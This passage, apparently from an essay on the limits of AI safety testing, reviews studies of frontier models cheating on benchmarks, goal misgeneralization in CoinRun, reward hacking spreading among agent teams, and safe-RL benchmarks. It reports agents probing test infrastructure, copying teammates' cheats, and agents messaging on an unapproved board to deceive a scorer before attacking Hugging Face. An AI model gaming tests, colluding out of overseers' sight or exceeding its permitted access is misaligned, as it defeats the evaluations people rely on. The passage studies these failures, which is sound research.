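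Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios are a fair sample of the ways an agent might cheat.

### How much cheating depends on how people count it

In AISI's cyber tests, models must search for a hidden piece of text without leaving the permitted part of a computer system. AISI counts an action as cheating if the model uses it as a shortcut and it is either outside the scope of the task or banned by the rules. In 475 runs per model, the cheating rates were 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The differences between the three GPT models are small enough to be chance.

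Estimates of cheating on a single benchmark can differ widely. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes audits of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. One earlier audit found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs, and another found it in 3.4 per cent of successful runs. Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 tasks and found cheating in 37.1 per cent of successful runs when the prompt did not forbid it.

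Part of the difference between the audits' results may come from their use of different denominators. In Kouremetis's test, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Passes with cheating therefore made up 37.1 per cent of all passes but about 15 per cent of all runs. The choice of models, their access to the internet and the auditor's definition of cheating can also change the result.

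Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. Across the prompts, a measure of their tendency to cheat fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Even with the strictest prompt, eight models passed some tasks by cheating, and the cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure. A tester who looked only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

Four models cheated more with the strictest prompt, but this finding is much weaker. The study contains 1,518 runs, one for each combination of model, task and prompt. Each model therefore had only 23 runs per prompt, and an increase of one or two cheating runs could easily be luck.

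### A skilled agent with the wrong goal

A well-measured result may not hold when the environment changes. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with an agent trained in CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. The levels otherwise varied, so the agent had to learn general skills for running and jumping.

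Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles well, but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go to the right end" had led to the same behaviour and the same reward, so no one could tell from the agent's score which goal it had learned. Placing the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels made the problem less common.

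This is strong evidence because the test moved the coin but left the basic skills the same. An agent that was merely confused would have hit obstacles or stopped moving. A variance penalty would not have exposed the problem, because both goals produced equally steady returns during training. Testing on thousands more levels with the coin on the right would not have exposed it either.

A similar ambiguity can arise with options. If a warehouse robot always finds packages beside the exit, an option that appears to fetch packages may have learned only to go to the exit. It could pass every test in that warehouse and still fail once someone rearranged the shelves.

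Policies trained in simulation can also work in the real world. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI trained a policy in simulation that could then turn a block with a physical robot hand. They varied the simulator's physics during training so that the policy could not rely on one exact value of friction or mass. The physical hand still managed fewer turns in a row than the simulated one, so the simulation was better evidence that the method could work than of how often it would fail.

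### More agents in the same test

A large system can have dangers that a small one does not. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, with six leading AI models and 20,111 agents in total. The agents shared a record of their submissions, so each could see how its teammates had approached a task.

Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. The share fell to 34 per cent when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. The effect carried over to a new task with an empty record, where 70 per cent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent if they had earlier seen an empty record.

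In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. If each of 256 agents independently had a 2 per cent chance of cheating, there would be a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one would cheat. A failure rate that looks low in a test of one agent can therefore be enough to start cheating that spreads through a large group.

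A test of one agent at a time cannot include exchanges between agents. Faisal reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's automatic scorer. Some of the agents in the benchmark went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Developers use more than fixed tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes such tests as a way to measure known risks, and adds monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that look for failures. It discusses external validity, or how far test results hold in real use, together with a model's awareness that it is being tested. The second concern does not apply to gridworld agents, because nothing in their training teaches them what a test is.

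### Do the best methods stay best?

The ranking of methods can also change between tests. This matters because a designer may not need a small test to predict exact failure rates if it identifies the best method. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a method for keeping an agent within a cost limit, comes with a proof that each update approximately respects the limit. When Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced CPO in 2017, it did better than a method with a Lagrange multiplier in several simulated robot tasks.

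In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, in which simulated robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they found that methods with a Lagrange multiplier kept to the cost limits more reliably than CPO. They suggested that approximation errors mattered more because the new tasks were harder. The assumptions behind CPO's proof fitted these tasks less well.

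The successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), includes tasks with several agents and tasks where the agent sees only camera images. It comes with a library of 16 algorithms, so researchers can compare the same methods across many tasks. These comparisons are useful because the tasks test different abilities. A robot that exceeds a speed limit can slow down, but one that has entered a narrow passage between hazards may have needed to choose another route much earlier.

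The Atari tests of Safe Option-Critic also give little reason to trust a ranking from a single task. Ranking the five penalty weights, including zero, by average score in each game gives a rank correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 between any two games, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Five weights are too few to estimate this correlation precisely.

Rankings of current AI models also depend on the hazard. Faisal notes that Google's newest Gemini models did well in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, but they cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. A company that needed protection against one hazard more than the other would not see this difference in a single safety ranking.

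### What small tests do well

Small tests are still useful. They take so little computing power that researchers can repeat them many times, and others can run the same code with new seeds. Training 29 agents in the four rooms is a much smaller job than training 29 Atari agents for 80 million frames each. If a method's apparent benefit disappears with more seeds in a gridworld, the researcher can skip the larger experiment.

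Small tests also make it easier to find the cause of a behaviour. Langosco and colleagues could move the coin and leave the rest of the game unchanged. In some experiments with modern AI models, Vaid changed only the label on a cheat, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the label. In a large deployment, the agent's tasks, users and software may all change at once, which makes the cause much harder to identify.

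Small tests are most useful for refuting general claims, because one counterexample is enough. When Leike and colleagues moved a bridge by one cell, two of the leading agents of the time could no longer cross the lava reliably. This was enough to show that success on the training map did not guarantee safe behaviour on a slightly different one. However, a failure in a small test counts against a method only if the method should work there. A large neural network might do badly in a tiny maze simply because it had too little data.

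A gridworld also has an advantage that its experimenters rarely use. When the rules of the environment are known and the agent has stopped learning, a researcher can calculate its failure probability without running any test episodes. Let F(s, ω) be the probability that an agent running option ω in state s eventually enters a forbidden cell, and let c(s′) be 1 if the next cell is forbidden and 0 otherwise. With the option's policy π_ω, its termination function β_ω and the policy over options π_Ω, the probability satisfies

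$$F(s,\omega) = \sum_a \pi_\omega(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Big[c(s') + (1-c(s'))\,G(s',\omega)\Big]$$

$$G(s',\omega) = (1-\beta_\omega(s'))\,F(s',\omega) + \beta_\omega(s')\sum_{\omega'}\pi_\Omega(\omega'\mid s')\,F(s',\omega')$$

Here G is the probability of a later failure if the next cell is safe, and it is zero once the agent reaches the goal. For episodes limited to 500 steps, the researcher sets F to zero everywhere and applies the equations 500 times. The four rooms have about 100 cells, so four options give only about 400 values to calculate.

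The result would be exact for each trained agent, even for failure rates far below one in a million, leaving only the variation between seeds to estimate. It would also show which cells each option is dangerous from. Neither version of *Safe Option-Critic* reports this probability for the frozen hallway.
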